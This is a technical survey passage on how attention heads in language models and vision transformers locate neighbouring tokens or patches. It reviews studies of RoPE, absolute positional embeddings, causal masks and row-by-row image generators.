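The lists in Cheng and colleagues may show the same effect. Of the seven first-layer Qwen heads that pass the threshold at offset −1, five also appear in the list for long offsets, three of them at every offset from −500 to −505. Repeated peaks in a head's score curve would produce this overlap, but confirming that they cause it would require restricting the rotations in those heads.

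### A proof that training can produce the pattern

Cheng and colleagues also prove that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, can produce a previous-token head under conditions like those they measured. Their model has two attention layers with one head each. It reads a list of inputs and answers, *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂ and so on, and must give the answer for a final input. The same unknown linear rule connects each input to its answer, and the inputs come from a small set of distinct vectors. The model can solve the task by finding an earlier copy of the final input and returning the answer that followed it.

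The proof makes several strong assumptions. Every token vector contains the same constant part, which serves as the cone's axis. The waves acting on that part add up to nearly a single spike, and the parts that carry content rotate only slowly. Training changes only the query matrices, first in one layer and then in the other.

Under these conditions, the first head learns to put at least 1 − ε of its weight on the previous token, where ε shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$ as the prompt length *N* grows. Each answer's vector then includes information about its input, and the second head learns to find the matching input. The cosine sums of the most active pairs in the three real models also have a spike, so the assumption about the waves has some basis in real models. But the proof establishes only that the conditions are sufficient in this small model.

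The head learns an offset of −1 because each answer in the task comes directly after its input. Cheng and colleagues say that, by the same argument, a head would learn an offset of −k if the answer always came k tokens after its input.

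## How does a vision transformer's head find a neighbouring patch?

Some heads in vision transformers attend to the patch above, below, left or right of the query in image after image. Researchers have found where these models store positional information, and how that differs between absolute embeddings and RoPE. But nobody seems to have analysed the mechanism of one of these heads as the studies in the previous section did for heads in GPT-2 and Gemma.

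### Neighbouring patches look alike

A head that matches similar content can look local without using position, because adjacent patches often show the same sky, fur or wall. In an invented example, a head's score for two patches is ten times their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The similarity is 1 for the query patch itself, 0.9 for the four patches beside it and 0.4 for the other 191. The head then puts 34 per cent of its weight on the query patch, 50 per cent on the four neighbours and 16 per cent on the rest of the image, so it would look like a soft local head.

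A head that attends to similar patches cannot easily reproduce the pattern of an offset local head, because similarity is symmetric. If a patch resembles its right-hand neighbour, that neighbour has a similar patch on its left. Averaged over many patches and images, the head would attend about equally to both sides.

### Similar patches early, dissimilar patches late

*Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) measured how far attention follows similarity in 16 models from six families. The study used 2,001 pictures, each showing a group of similar objects and one odd one out. In each picture, the researchers took one query patch from the odd object and one from the group, then measured how much attention went from each patch to the same kind of object, the other kind and the background. In most models, the early layers attended mainly to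 the same kind of object. Later layers attended more to the background or the other kind.

The researchers also examined the weights directly. Leaving out the usual division, a singular value decomposition splits a head's score into a sum of simple terms:

$$x_iW_QW_K^{\top}x_j^{\top} = \sum_n \sigma_n\,(x_i\cdot u_n)(v_n\cdot x_j).$$

In each term, a patch whose vector points along $u_n$ attends to patches whose vectors point along $v_n$, with strength $\sigma_n$. Patches therefore attend to patches like themselves when the two directions coincide, and to different ones when the directions are at right angles. The average cosine similarity between the two directions, weighted by strength, is high in the early layers and falls with depth, in some models to about zero. It rises again in the last few layers of several models, including DINO and SimMIM, which learns to fill in hidden parts of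 images. SimMIM lost this late rise after further training on classification. Vectors inside a transformer tend to point in roughly similar directions, and correcting for this weakens the preference for similar patches but doesn't remove the trend with depth.

The early layers' preference for similar vectors can still reflect position. With absolute embeddings, nearby patches have similar vectors partly because of their positions. Pan and colleagues report that some of the early direction pairs represent position. A head that matches each position with similar positions is a soft local head that doesn't depend on content.

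Even an offset local head could be mistaken for one that matches similar patches, because its query and key directions can be nearly the same. Suppose a positional direction turns by 180° across the 14 columns of the grid, or about 13° per column. To attend to the patch on the right, a head has to match each query direction with a key direction 13° further on, and the cosine similarity of the two is about 0.97. The high cosine similarities in early layers therefore fit content matching, soft local heads and offset local heads equally well.

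Content can also produce a preferred direction. In one of the direction pairs from DINO, the lower part of a car attends to the car's upper part and wheels. A head with many such matches could attend upwards on average, because most photographs are the right way up. Content matches are less likely to produce a preference for left or right, since most scenes could equally well be mirrored.

### Heads that ignore the picture

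In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for heads whose attention pattern stays the same from image to image. They examined four vision transformers and described one in detail, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and a 14 × 14 grid of patches. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs from the ten categories that the model classified best and the ten it classified worst.

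For each head and image, they kept the top 1 per cent of the attention weights between patches, or about two per query. They trained a small network to compress the resulting maps, then plotted them so that similar maps lay close together. For some heads, the maps from all the images formed a tight, separate cluster, so the head's pattern hardly depended on the picture. These content-agnostic heads were mostly in the lower layers. The maps of most higher-layer heads were scattered because their attention depended on the objects in each image.

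Counting layers from zero, four heads in layer 1 attend to the patch on the right, below, on the left and above, respectively. Layer 2 has four more heads with similar patterns. In layer 4, some heads attend to several patches above or below the query.

In the layer 2 head that reads downwards, the patches in the bottom row have no patch below them, and they attend to the class token instead. Under the squared-distance score described earlier, they would attend mostly to themselves. A head could produce the observed pattern by always giving the class token a score between those of the target patch and the other patches. If the patch below scores 12, the class token 8 and every other patch 0, a patch in the interior gives 98 per cent of its attention to the patch below it, and a patch in the bottom row gives 94 per cent to the class token. The apostrophe head in Gemma uses the start-of-text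 marker as a default in much the same way.

This switch at the edge is good evidence that the heads use position, because a head that matched content would not change its behaviour exactly along the bottom row. The method is limited, though, because it keeps only the top 1 per cent of weights, which shows where a head attends most but not how much weight it puts there.

Li, Wang and colleagues also disabled heads one at a time by setting their attention to zero. Disabling the upward-reading head in layer 1 changed that layer's output substantially but barely affected the model's predictions. They suggest that the upward-reading head in layer 2 compensates, but they did not disable both together. Disabling a strict local head in layer 0 affected the predictions far more.

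### Shuffling the patches

In ordinary photographs, content and position always go together. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, separates them by moving the patch vectors to random places in the grid before the first block. The positional information stays where it was, so whichever patch lands in row 5, column 8 gets the embedding or rotation for that place.

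In the invented example above, shuffling would cut the weight on the four adjacent places from 50 per cent to about 1.4 per cent on average, because the similar patches would be elsewhere. A head that follows position would keep attending to the same places. Cheng and colleagues use random tokens to run a similar test on text.

Mannes applied the control to the vectors in the residual stream, and did not test individual heads. His measure, the spatial similarity–distance correlation or SSDC, compares every pair of patches:

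$$\text{SSDC} = \rho\,(S_{ij},\,-D_{ij}).$$

$S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, $D_{ij}$ is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the patches, and ρ is the rank correlation over all pairs. A ρ of 1 means closer patches always have more similar vectors, and 0 means distance and similarity are unrelated.

On ordinary images, an untrained network without positional information already scores 0.57 to 0.64, so the confound is large. Mannes then trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet categories. The model without positional information also developed spatial structure on ordinary images, but its SSDC fell to almost zero when he shuffled the patches. Models with learned embeddings, sine-wave embeddings or RoPE kept a substantial part of their SSDC.

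Another model had positional embeddings, but Mannes reshuffled its patches at every training step. Its SSDC also fell to almost zero under the test, so besides having embeddings, a model has to learn from images in which each embedding always belongs to the same place.

The positional signal also has to be strong enough. Mannes shrank the learned positional embeddings of a trained model and measured how much SSDC rose across the first block on shuffled patches. The rise was 0.47 at full size, 0.05 at half size and zero at 40 per cent. *Geometry without Position?* (2026) likewise concludes that positional embeddings cause the spatial structure in a vision transformer's vectors. Heads could use this structure to read from a neighbouring patch, but these results do not show that any head does.

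### Twenty features for rows and columns

In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes and four co-authors looked for the source of this structure in nine pretrained models: four with absolute embeddings, four with RoPE and one with both, all on a 14 × 14 grid. Besides SSDC on shuffled patches, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a patch's row, column or exact place from its vector. Guessing would be right 7.1 per cent of the time for a row or column and 0.5 per cent for an exact place.

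Models with absolute position embeddings have spatial structure from the start. The main one, trained on image labels, reaches 93 per cent of its peak SSDC by block 2 (counting from zero). RoPE models start with almost no spatial structure and reach 68 to 100 per cent of their peak SSDC by block 4.

To find where the absolute models store position, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors entering block 2. This network rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 64 out of 3,840. For every place in the grid, they selected the feature most specific to its row and the one most specific to its column. Many places shared features, so this gave only 20 distinct features in the main model and 18 to 24 in the others. In the main model, nearly every one covers a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns. Together the bands cover the grid, and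 they don't move when the patches are shuffled.

The researchers then edited these features. An autoencoder never reproduces a vector perfectly, so in the runs below they added the reconstruction error back, which left everything except the chosen features unchanged. The last row is a separate test without the autoencoder.

| Edit to the main model | SSDC at block 2 | Exact place read correctly | ImageNet accuracy |
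|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 100% | 81.2% |
| Position features set to zero | 0.25 | 67% | 61.5% |
| Equally active random features set to zero | 0.76 | – | 76.6% |
| Position features swapped with those of the same place in another image | 0.76 | 99.9% | 80.8% |
| Position features swapped between places in the same image | 0.14 | 61% | 56.0% |
| Whole positional embedding removed at the input | 0.01 | 0.6% | 24.9% |

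Removing any set of active features lowers accuracy somewhat, but removing the position features lowers it by 15 points more in this model and by 14 to 19 points more across the three that can classify images. The two swaps are stronger evidence. Both give every patch position features from a real image, but only the swap within an image gives patches the wrong position. That swap lowers accuracy by 24 to 31 points more than the other, so the classifier depends on the position that the features represent.

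The vision transformer encodes a patch's row and column in largely separate features. Setting the row features to zero lowers a probe's R² for the row (from 0.99 to 0.51 in the main model) and leaves its column estimate almost unchanged. Setting the column features to zero worsens the column estimate and leaves the row estimate almost unchanged.

Later blocks do not recover the lost position information. In the runs without the remainder, the probe's accuracy on exact places stays low from block 2 to block 11 in all four models, never rising by more than 1.5 points. Each model adds its position embedding only once, so later blocks have no second source of position.

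### Are the features precise enough to find a neighbour?

The main model has nine column bands for 14 columns, so some adjacent columns share a band. A head that reads exactly one patch to the right has to distinguish these columns. It might use small differences in how strongly a feature responds within its band, or information outside the 20 features. Plenty of position information lies outside them. The probe still finds the exact place 67 per cent of the time when the researchers remove the features and keep the remainder, but only about 20 per cent of the time when they remove the remainder and keep the features.

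Removing the embedding reduces the probe to guessing, so both kinds of information come from the embedding. In GPT-2, by contrast, early previous-token heads hardly changed when neighbouring tokens started with the same position vector.

The heads probably don't read the embedding in its original form. In another experiment, the researchers ran each image twice, once in order and once shuffled, and copied one component's output from the ordered run into the shuffled one. Copying the first MLP's output restored 80 to 83 per cent of the SSDC that shuffling had removed from the final block. An MLP is the part of a block that processes each patch separately. An output from a different image worked just as well if the positions matched, so the MLP was supplying position. The directional heads that Li, Wang and colleagues found in layers 1 and 2 come after this MLP.

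Those heads would also be a good test of the 20 features. The edits are made at the input to block 2, so they can affect directional heads in block 2 but not those in block 1. If swapping the features between places redirected the attention of the block 2 heads, that would show that these heads use the features to find a neighbour. The researchers measured how the edits affected probes, SSDC and accuracy, but did not report attention maps for individual heads after the edits.

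### Separate rotations for rows and columns

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* examines four RoPE models in which each head has 32 rotating pairs, half for rows and half for columns. Any pair can be stopped from rotating without changing anything else in the head.

With all rotations off, SSDC fell to 0.02 or less and both probes fell to chance. With only the row rotations off, the row probe fell to chance, while the column probe stayed within 7 points of its usual accuracy. With only the column rotations off, the column probe fell to chance and the row probe held up. In the two models where this was tested, switching off 16 random pairs left both probes well above chance.

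Turning off all rotations also cut ImageNet accuracy from 84.6 to 38.8 per cent in naver ViT-B, a ViT-Base classifier. Giving patches rotations from other positions lowered it slightly further, to about 34 per cent. The loss therefore comes from missing position information and not just from the model's unfamiliarity with unrotated queries and keys.

RoPE models do not seem to need a precise record of each patch's position. At block 4, a probe identifies a patch's exact position only 16 to 32 per cent of the time in these models, against 95 per cent in the main absolute-position model. A RoPE head can still read from the patch to its right because it needs only the offset between the two patches.

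### How the border supplies absolute position

Even if rotations encode only offsets, a probe can still read a patch's row or column, mostly because of the border. At block 4, the row and column probes are right for 95 to 100 per cent of patches on the border and 14 to 56 per cent at the centre, with accuracy falling steadily in between.

An offset local head could produce this pattern. For example, a head that reads from the patch above has no target in the top row, so it attends to something else there and adds different information to those patches. In the next block, patches in the second row can read that information from the top row, and it can spread inwards block by block. The researchers did not trace such a chain, and other heads could also detect the border, but the edge behaviour that Li, Wang and colleagues observed in an absolute model is the kind of signal the chain would require.

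The class token and registers are another possible source. They receive no rotation, so their keys behave as if they sat at one fixed point, and a patch's score with them can vary with the patch's own position. With all attention from patches to these tokens blocked, the probes were still right for 72 to 91 per cent of edge patches at block 4. The border is therefore the main anchor, but the tokens also contribute. Blocking this attention lowered the accuracy of the three RoPE classifiers by 1.8, 8.0 and 9.5 points, and in DINOv3 it removed four fifths of the SSDC at block 4.

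### Rebuilding position after six blocks without it

The researchers next switched off all rotations in blocks 0 to 5 and restored them from block 6. They rescaled SSDC so that 0 meant no positional information and 1 meant the undamaged model. By block 11, rescaled SSDC had recovered to between 0.50 and 0.71 in the four models. Longer gaps left fewer blocks in which to recover. In naver ViT-B, rescaled SSDC reached 1.02 when rotations were missing from blocks 0 to 2, but only 0.28 when they were missing from blocks 0 to 8.

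The contrast with absolute models is partly due to the test, which gave RoPE models their source of position back at block 6 but never gave absolute models their embedding again. An absolute model might also recover if its embedding were added again at a later block. The experiment shows that RoPE provides position repeatedly, but not that RoPE models are better at repairing damage from the same starting point.

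The model with both encodings allows a fairer comparison, because either encoding can be removed while all the other weights stay the same. Without the rotations, the model's SSDC stays close to normal through block 6 and then collapses. Without the embedding, it starts near zero and climbs to 0.42 by block 11, about the normal level. Removing the rotations also slightly improves the probe's accuracy on exact positions at block 4, from 85.1 to 88.6 per cent, yet ImageNet accuracy falls from 80.5 to 37.4 per cent. The position information in the vectors evidently doesn't replace what the heads get from the rotations.

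### Heads that restore one axis

To identify the heads that rebuild position, the researchers repeated the test with one axis's rotations removed from blocks 0 to 5. They then restored those rotations in every head but one and measured how much less the probe for that axis recovered. Differences below about 1.2 points could be noise.

| Model | Head | Loss in row accuracy (points) | Loss in column accuracy (points) |
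|---|---|---|---|
| naver ViT-B | 6 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| reg1-gap ViT-B | 7 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| reg1-gap ViT-B | 3 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B | 2 | 0.9 | 9.3 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B | 1 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

Most of the important heads mainly restore one axis, but DINOv3's head 1 restores both. In the smaller naver ViT-S, the head that restored the most SSDC had no clear effect on either probe.

Each "head" in this experiment is six heads, one from each of blocks 6 to 11. The researchers removed rotations from all six together because they have the same number, but they share no weights, so one of them could account for the whole effect. The researchers acknowledge that testing each head in each block separately would settle this.

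They also tested whether the rebuilding matters for classification. In naver ViT-B, losing the rotations in blocks 0 to 5 reduces accuracy from 84.6 to 70.5 per cent. Keeping head 6's rotations off afterwards lowers it by another 4.3 points, more than for any other head. In the other two classifiers, the head that restores the most SSDC is again the one whose loss lowers accuracy most, by 5.7 and 7.6 points. The researchers had chosen all three heads by SSDC before measuring accuracy, and the probability of picking the head with the largest effect in every model by chance is 1 in 864.

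In undamaged models the same heads matter much less. Removing their rotations causes a drop of only 0.4 to 1.2 points, and in each of the three classifiers, removing some other head's rotations causes a larger drop. The ranking therefore shows which heads help after unusual damage, but it may not show which ones the model relies on for position in normal use.

### Are the rebuilding heads offset local heads?

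The top rebuilding heads have attention distances similar to those of the heads that contribute most to early spatial structure, but they attend slightly nearer and more narrowly. The researchers say these statistics do not explain what the rebuilding heads compute.

An offset local head, such as one that reads from the patch above, would fit the results. This head behaves differently in the top row, which can help to restore the row, but it behaves the same in every column, so it gives little help with the column. A head that attends to the whole row above, or to several rows above, would also help mainly with rows. In a model with separate row and column rotations, a head's positional kernel is a row factor times a column factor, so it can take any of these forms. Re-centred attention maps like those of Walmer and colleagues would distinguish them.

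*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* shows where the two kinds of model hold position information and which groups of heads help to restore it, but it does not explain how an offset local head gives one neighbouring patch the highest score.

### Are the queries and keys nearly constant?

Work on text suggests that a head in a RoPE vision transformer probably finds a neighbouring patch by the same mechanism as a previous-token head in Gemma, applied once to each axis. If the head had the same query and key vectors for every patch, its score would be the sum of a row term and a column term that depend only on the offset between patches. The head would attend to the patch on the right if the row waves reinforced one another at offset 0 and the column waves at +1. It needs both terms because without the row term it would attend to the whole column on the right.

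Cheng and colleagues found nearly constant queries or keys in the fixed-offset heads of three language models. Nobody seems to have published a test of the same property in fixed-offset vision heads. *RoLA* (2026), which studies attention in a model that generates video, has the nearest measurement. It compares the positional kernel of full attention with an approximation that takes less compute, and tests how many rotating dimensions the approximation needs. But it averages queries and keys over heads, so it cannot show whether they are unusually constant in fixed-offset heads.

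The singular value analysis by Pan and colleagues doesn't answer the question either, because it examines the weight matrices rather than the queries and keys they produce. Cheng and colleagues found that in the text heads, the weight matrices have much higher rank than the queries and keys. Pan and colleagues also leave out the constants that some models, such as Qwen, add to their queries and keys.

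In a vision transformer with absolute embeddings, an offset local head needs queries that change with position. Without rotations or a mask, patches with identical queries would all attend to the same places, as they do with an attention sink. In the squared-distance construction, two of the query's three entries vary across the grid, so the queries would span three dimensions instead of the one that constant queries span.

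The test for these models is whether the queries and keys vary with position but hardly at all with content. Shuffling the patches would check this directly. If so, the query at a given position should stay almost the same whichever patch is there. For RoPE models, a researcher could select heads that keep their offset when the patches are shuffled, then apply Cheng and colleagues' rank measure to their queries and keys before rotation.

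## Does the causal mask make the difference?

The previous-token heads of GPT-2 and Gemma process text with a causal mask, while the offset local heads of vision transformers process images without one. Separating the effects of these two differences requires evidence from text models without a causal mask and image models with one.

| | With a causal mask | Without a causal mask |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Previous-token heads, in GPT-2, Gemma, Llama and Qwen | Previous-token and next-token heads, in translation encoders, BERT and small diffusion language models |
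| Images | Attention to adjacent patches and to the same column in earlier rows, in models that generate images row by row; few results for single heads | Offset local heads pointing up, down, left and right, in standard vision transformers |

### Neighbouring words without a mask

In the transformer that Vaswani and colleagues designed for translation, the encoder processes the source sentence without a causal mask, and the decoder produces the translation with one. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied the encoders of models that translate English into Russian, German and French. Each encoder has six layers of eight heads.

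They call a head positional if its largest weight falls at one particular offset at least 90 per cent of the time. In practice, that offset was always −1 or +1. The rule doesn't depend on the size of the weight, but in every positional head the largest weight also averages more than 0.8. At most 10 per cent of tokens have their largest weight elsewhere, and these can contribute at most 0.1 to that average, so the average weight at the preferred offset must be roughly 0.7 or more. GPT-2's L3H3, which relies on the mask, reaches about 0.67.

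Grammar could produce part of this pattern. In one of their datasets, always guessing the most common offset finds the other half of an adjective–noun pair 72 per cent of the time. But linking adjectives to nouns doesn't require a head to attend to the adjacent word from a verb or a preposition, so a head with that function would be unlikely to pass a 90 per cent rule that covers every token.

Voita and colleagues then removed encoder heads to test which ones mattered for translation. They multiplied each head's output by an adjustable gate, penalised open gates, and continued training with the decoder frozen. The gates became almost fully open or fully closed. For English to Russian, an encoder with 10 of its 48 heads scored within 0.15 points of the full model on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. A model trained on film subtitles and pruned to 17 heads still had every type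 of head they had identified, including the positional ones. With fewer heads, some positional heads also began to track grammatical relations. Pruning therefore removes adjacent-word heads late, although the subtitle model lost only 0.25 points with four heads left.

BERT, which learns by filling in blanks in a text, also has some heads that attend to the previous token and others that attend to the next. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019), in *EXBERT*, examined one that attends to the next token. They started from the word *of* in *the din of her city* and searched *The Wizard of Oz* for the 50 tokens at which the head's output was most similar. At all 50, the head attended most to the following word. The search favours prepositions in similar phrases, so the sample is narrow and doesn't show how often the head attends to the next word in ordinary text. Hoover and colleagues credit an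 earlier study by Clark and colleagues (2019) with the more general finding that some BERT heads attend to tokens at a fixed offset.

### The same small network with and without a mask

In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) made a more controlled comparison. They trained small GPT-style models and small diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in blanks over several passes and can attend in both directions. Both kinds had one to three attention layers, 16 heads per layer and no MLPs, and were trained on the same web text. They still differed in training task as well as mask.

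The test used sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first. A model can fill in a blank in one half by finding the same neighbours in the other half and copying the token between them. The score is the rise in the log probability of the correct token over a sequence that does not repeat. A score of 2 nats (natural-log units) means the correct token became about seven times as probable.

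Catruna and Radoi analysed the heads of six diffusion models and found one dominant previous-token head and one dominant next-token head in the first layer of each. The models scored between 3.5 and 4.9 nats. Replacing the previous-token head's output with its average lowered the score by 2.1 to 3.3 nats, and doing the same to the next-token head lowered it by 1.6 to 3.3. Weaker heads attended two tokens away in either direction, and replacing the output of one of those lowered the score by only 0.4 to 0.7 nats.

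Because these heads are in the first layer, no earlier head can have passed them information about neighbours. The models also have no causal mask to supply position, and random tokens carry no information about what lies beside them. The heads must therefore find their neighbours from the positional embeddings added at the input, whereas GPT-2's early previous-token heads hardly use the fine detail in their positional embeddings.

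Removing the causal mask did not make the models better at using the text to the left of the blank. With only the four nearest tokens on the left visible, the two-layer diffusion models scored 2.23 nats, against 3.46 for the GPT-style models. The diffusion models scored 4.39 nats with four tokens visible on each side, so the gain came from the added context on the right. Catruna and Radoi traced individual heads only in the diffusion models, so their results don't show whether the GPT-style models found the previous token in the same way.

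### Position from the mask alone

A causal language model performs almost as well without positional encodings as with them. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained causal models with 1.3 billion parameters using four ways of handling position. They also trained bidirectional models, which fill in blanks as BERT does. The table gives the perplexities (lower is better).

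| Positional information | Causal model | Bidirectional model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned embeddings | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sine waves | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| Penalty that grows with distance (ALiBi) | 12.51 | 4.00 |

Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, because the two tasks differ in difficulty. Compared with using learned embeddings, leaving out positional information barely hurts performance in the causal column but severely degrades it in the bidirectional column.

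The causal model without position encodings uses word order. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen token, the model's loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. They also trained probes to estimate each token's position from its vector. The probes did no better than chance after the first layer, but clearly improved within four layers. By the middle of the network, they were about as accurate as in the model with learned position embeddings.

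Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the model infers how many tokens each position can attend to. If the text begins with a start marker, a simple head could do this by spreading its weight evenly over those tokens. At position *n* the marker gets a weight of 1/*n*, so its share of the head's output indicates the token's position. The weight changes less between neighbouring positions later in the text, falling from 0.100 to 0.091 between positions 10 and 11 but by only a millionth between positions 1,000 and 1,001. The probes were likewise more accurate near the start of the text than further along.

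The causal mask provides information about position even without training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) tested a causal transformer with random, frozen weights and random input vectors. A probe could still estimate positions, and it did better when the network had more layers.

The figure of 147 exaggerates what bidirectional attention generally loses without positional information, because every blank in the fill-in task starts with the same vector. Without a causal mask or positional information, identical inputs give identical outputs, so the model has to make the same prediction for every blank in a text. Patches in a photograph are rarely identical, which may partly explain why the vision transformer that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained without positional information lost only about three points of accuracy.

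### One layer or many

These results do not contradict the proof by Barbero and colleagues that a first-layer head without positional encoding cannot learn the previous-token pattern. The proof does not cover later layers, and the models that Haviv and colleagues trained have 24 layers.

Extra depth changes the outcome in the proof's example, a start marker followed by the same word twice. If a first-layer head spreads its weight evenly, the marker makes up half of its output at the first copy and a third at the second. The copies then differ, so a second-layer head can attend more to either one.

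A longer run of the same word is harder. With a single averaging head and no MLP, the score that a query gives each copy is a constant plus a multiple of 1/*n*. This score either only rises or only falls along the run, so the highest-scoring copy is the first or the current one, never the previous one. GPT-2's early heads avoid this on ordinary text by suppressing the current token, but here that would suppress every copy. The network needs another component, such as a second first-layer head that gives the marker a different weight. The difference between two such curves can rise and then fall, which allows a peak in the middle of the run. An MLP between the layers could also create such a peak.

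Barbero and colleagues cite a more general proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues that a transformer can in principle recover absolute positions from the causal mask. The proof relies on the universal approximation theorem, under which a large enough network can approximate any function in a very broad class as closely as desired. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that they would fit in a network of ordinary size or that training would find them, which Barbero and colleagues consider a practical limitation.

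The two proofs are therefore compatible. It is still unknown whether causal models without positional encodings form previous-token heads. Low perplexity and accurate probes suggest that these models find recent words by some means, but neither measures where a head attends.

### Why an image gets no direction from attention

Adding layers does not solve this problem for a vision transformer without positional information. As *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains, without a mask or encodings, shuffling the patches only shuffles each layer's outputs. No head in any layer can therefore favour a patch because it is on the right. A standard vision transformer has to get direction from its positional encoding.

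One could also add a mask to a vision transformer, as *LookHere* (Fuller, Kyrollos and colleagues, 2024) does with two-dimensional masks modelled on the causal mask. In its version of ViT-Base, eight of the 12 heads in each layer can attend only within a wedge that starts at the query patch and points up, down, left, right or along a diagonal. The other four can attend to the whole image. Inside each wedge, a penalty lowers a patch's attention score in proportion to its distance from the query. The model has no positional embeddings. The researchers tried wedges of 180, 90 and 45 degrees.

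They compared these versions with seven other ways of encoding position, training each on ImageNet with eight combinations of settings. The last column of the table gives the results of a test of spatial detail, in which a single linear layer labels the regions of a picture from the frozen patch vectors.

| Source of position | Accuracy, best run | Accuracy, average | Region labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
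| Learned embeddings | 79.5% | 77.4% | 29.5 |
| Distance penalty only | 79.5% | 77.3% | 26.2 |
| Axial RoPE | 80.4% | 78.4% | 29.9 |
| Masks, 180° | 81.3% | 80.0% | 32.4 |
| Masks, 90° | 81.0% | 79.9% | 32.6 |
| Masks, 45° | 81.1% | 79.7% | 32.7 |

The most useful comparison is with the version that has only a distance penalty, because Fuller and colleagues treat it as LookHere without its masks. The masks add 1.5 to 1.8 points to the best accuracy and over six points to the labelling score. The gap widens on images larger than those used in training. When the models are trained at 224 × 224 pixels and tested at 1,024 × 1,024, the 45-degree version of LookHere beats the penalty-only version by 9.5 points.

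A mask can give image heads a useful direction, but not a fixed offset. A head limited to a 90-degree field to the right is a one-sided soft local head, and it reads from a single patch only if the penalty or the content narrows its attention further. Masking one side in text leaves a single nearest neighbour, while in an image it still leaves several patches close to the query.

These masks could also supply absolute position, as the causal mask does in text. The number of patches a head can attend to depends only on the query's column if the head has a 180-degree view to the right, and only on the row if the view points up. Locating a patch takes both counts, whereas one causal mask is enough to locate a token. The distance penalty would make such counts hard to recover far from the edges, and the LookHere experiments did not test for them.

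### Heads that look upwards without any directional signal

Fuller and colleagues found heads that attend to the area above the query in models without masks too. One was in a model that learns a separate score for each pair of row and column offsets, so it can easily favour that direction. Another was in the model with only a distance penalty. This is more surprising because the penalty is the same above and below the query.

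That second head must be using content. Reversing the order of the rows of patches would leave all the distances between patches unchanged. The model would therefore process the reversed picture exactly as it does the original, except that every attention map would be upside down and this head would attend below the query. It can attend above the query on average only because the upper and lower parts of photographs tend to differ, with sky more often at the top and ground at the bottom.

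The evidence for this head is an attention map averaged over 5,000 images, with the query in the centre. A head that followed position would give a similar map. Knowing how the model encodes position was more useful here than the map for telling the two apart.

On larger images, the upward-looking heads in both models also attended to other parts of the picture, whereas a hard-coded mask keeps its direction at any image size. Fuller and colleagues think the heads' change in behaviour explains why the unmasked models lose so much accuracy on larger images.

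### Images generated row by row

Some image generators, much like GPT, predict tokens one at a time with a causal mask. They turn a picture into a grid of tokens and order them row by row. *Direction-Aware Diagonal Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) points out that this order limits a token to information from above and from its left. The token can use only four of its eight neighbours, the one on its left and the three in the row above.

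The oldest and best evidence on single heads in such a model comes from *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* (Child, Gray and colleagues, 2019), which trained a 128-layer network to generate the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Many of the early layers learned local patterns that resemble convolution. Layers 19 and 20 split attention into a row pattern and a column pattern. In the second half of the network, heads typically attended to few positions and only for particular inputs. The researchers chose these examples by eye and did not count heads or measure how much weight falls at each offset.

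Child and colleagues then built these patterns into a form of attention that needs less compute. One head attends to a stretch of preceding positions about as long as an image row, and another attends to earlier positions at multiples of that length. This suits images, where those positions lie in the column above the current pixel. On text, they found that the network can fail to pass information along properly, because a word exactly 128 tokens back has no special connection to the current one. The causal mask is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the data.

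More recent generators show the same column structure. *ZipAR* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) finds diagonal stripes at fixed intervals in the attention maps of Lumina-mGPT and LlamaGen, and these stripes correspond to the same column in earlier rows. *Anchor Token Matching* (2025) reports that LlamaGen's attention is high for adjacent tokens and rises again every 32 tokens, the width of the grid. *Hawk* (2025) finds that Lumina-mGPT's average attention concentrates on the first image token and on tokens close to the current one in the picture. *Autoregressive Image Generation Needs Only a Few Lines of Cached Tokens* (2025) finds that a row depends mainly on nearby rows and on the initial tokens that carry the prompt.

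These maps do not separate individual heads, so stripes at −1 and −32 could come from two fixed-offset heads, one head with two peaks, or many heads that attend by content, since patches in the same column often belong to the same object. Researchers could also look for such heads in the language part of a vision-language model, which commonly processes patches in row order with a causal mask.

An experiment by He and colleagues bears on how much the previous token matters at the start of a row, where that token lies at the opposite edge of the picture. Their method speeds up generation by starting a new row before the row above is complete, so the previous token may not exist yet. For LlamaGen, they fill the gap with a value taken from the nearest finished token. With new rows starting after at least 16 of 24 tokens, generation took 27 per cent fewer steps and image quality was unchanged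 (3.14 against 3.16 on a measure where lower is better). The model evidently does not need the true previous token at the start of each row, but the stand-in may often resemble it, so the result does not show that the model ignores that position.

*HART* (2024) describes a generator that works in a different order, producing a whole picture at low resolution and then again at higher ones. All the tokens of one resolution can attend to each other. Within the final resolution, each token attends mostly to its immediate neighbours, much as in a convolution. Local attention thus appears in both kinds of image generator.

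### What the mask is needed for

GPT-2's early heads use a score that rises with position until the causal mask cuts it off. This puts most of the weight at the end of the visible sequence, which is the left-hand patch in an image read row by row. Attention to the patch directly above would be hard to explain this way. If the scores rise by 1 per token on a grid 32 patches wide, that patch gets less than 10⁻¹³ times the weight of the patch on the left. Even with a causal mask, a head that reads from directly above needs a score that peaks at that offset.

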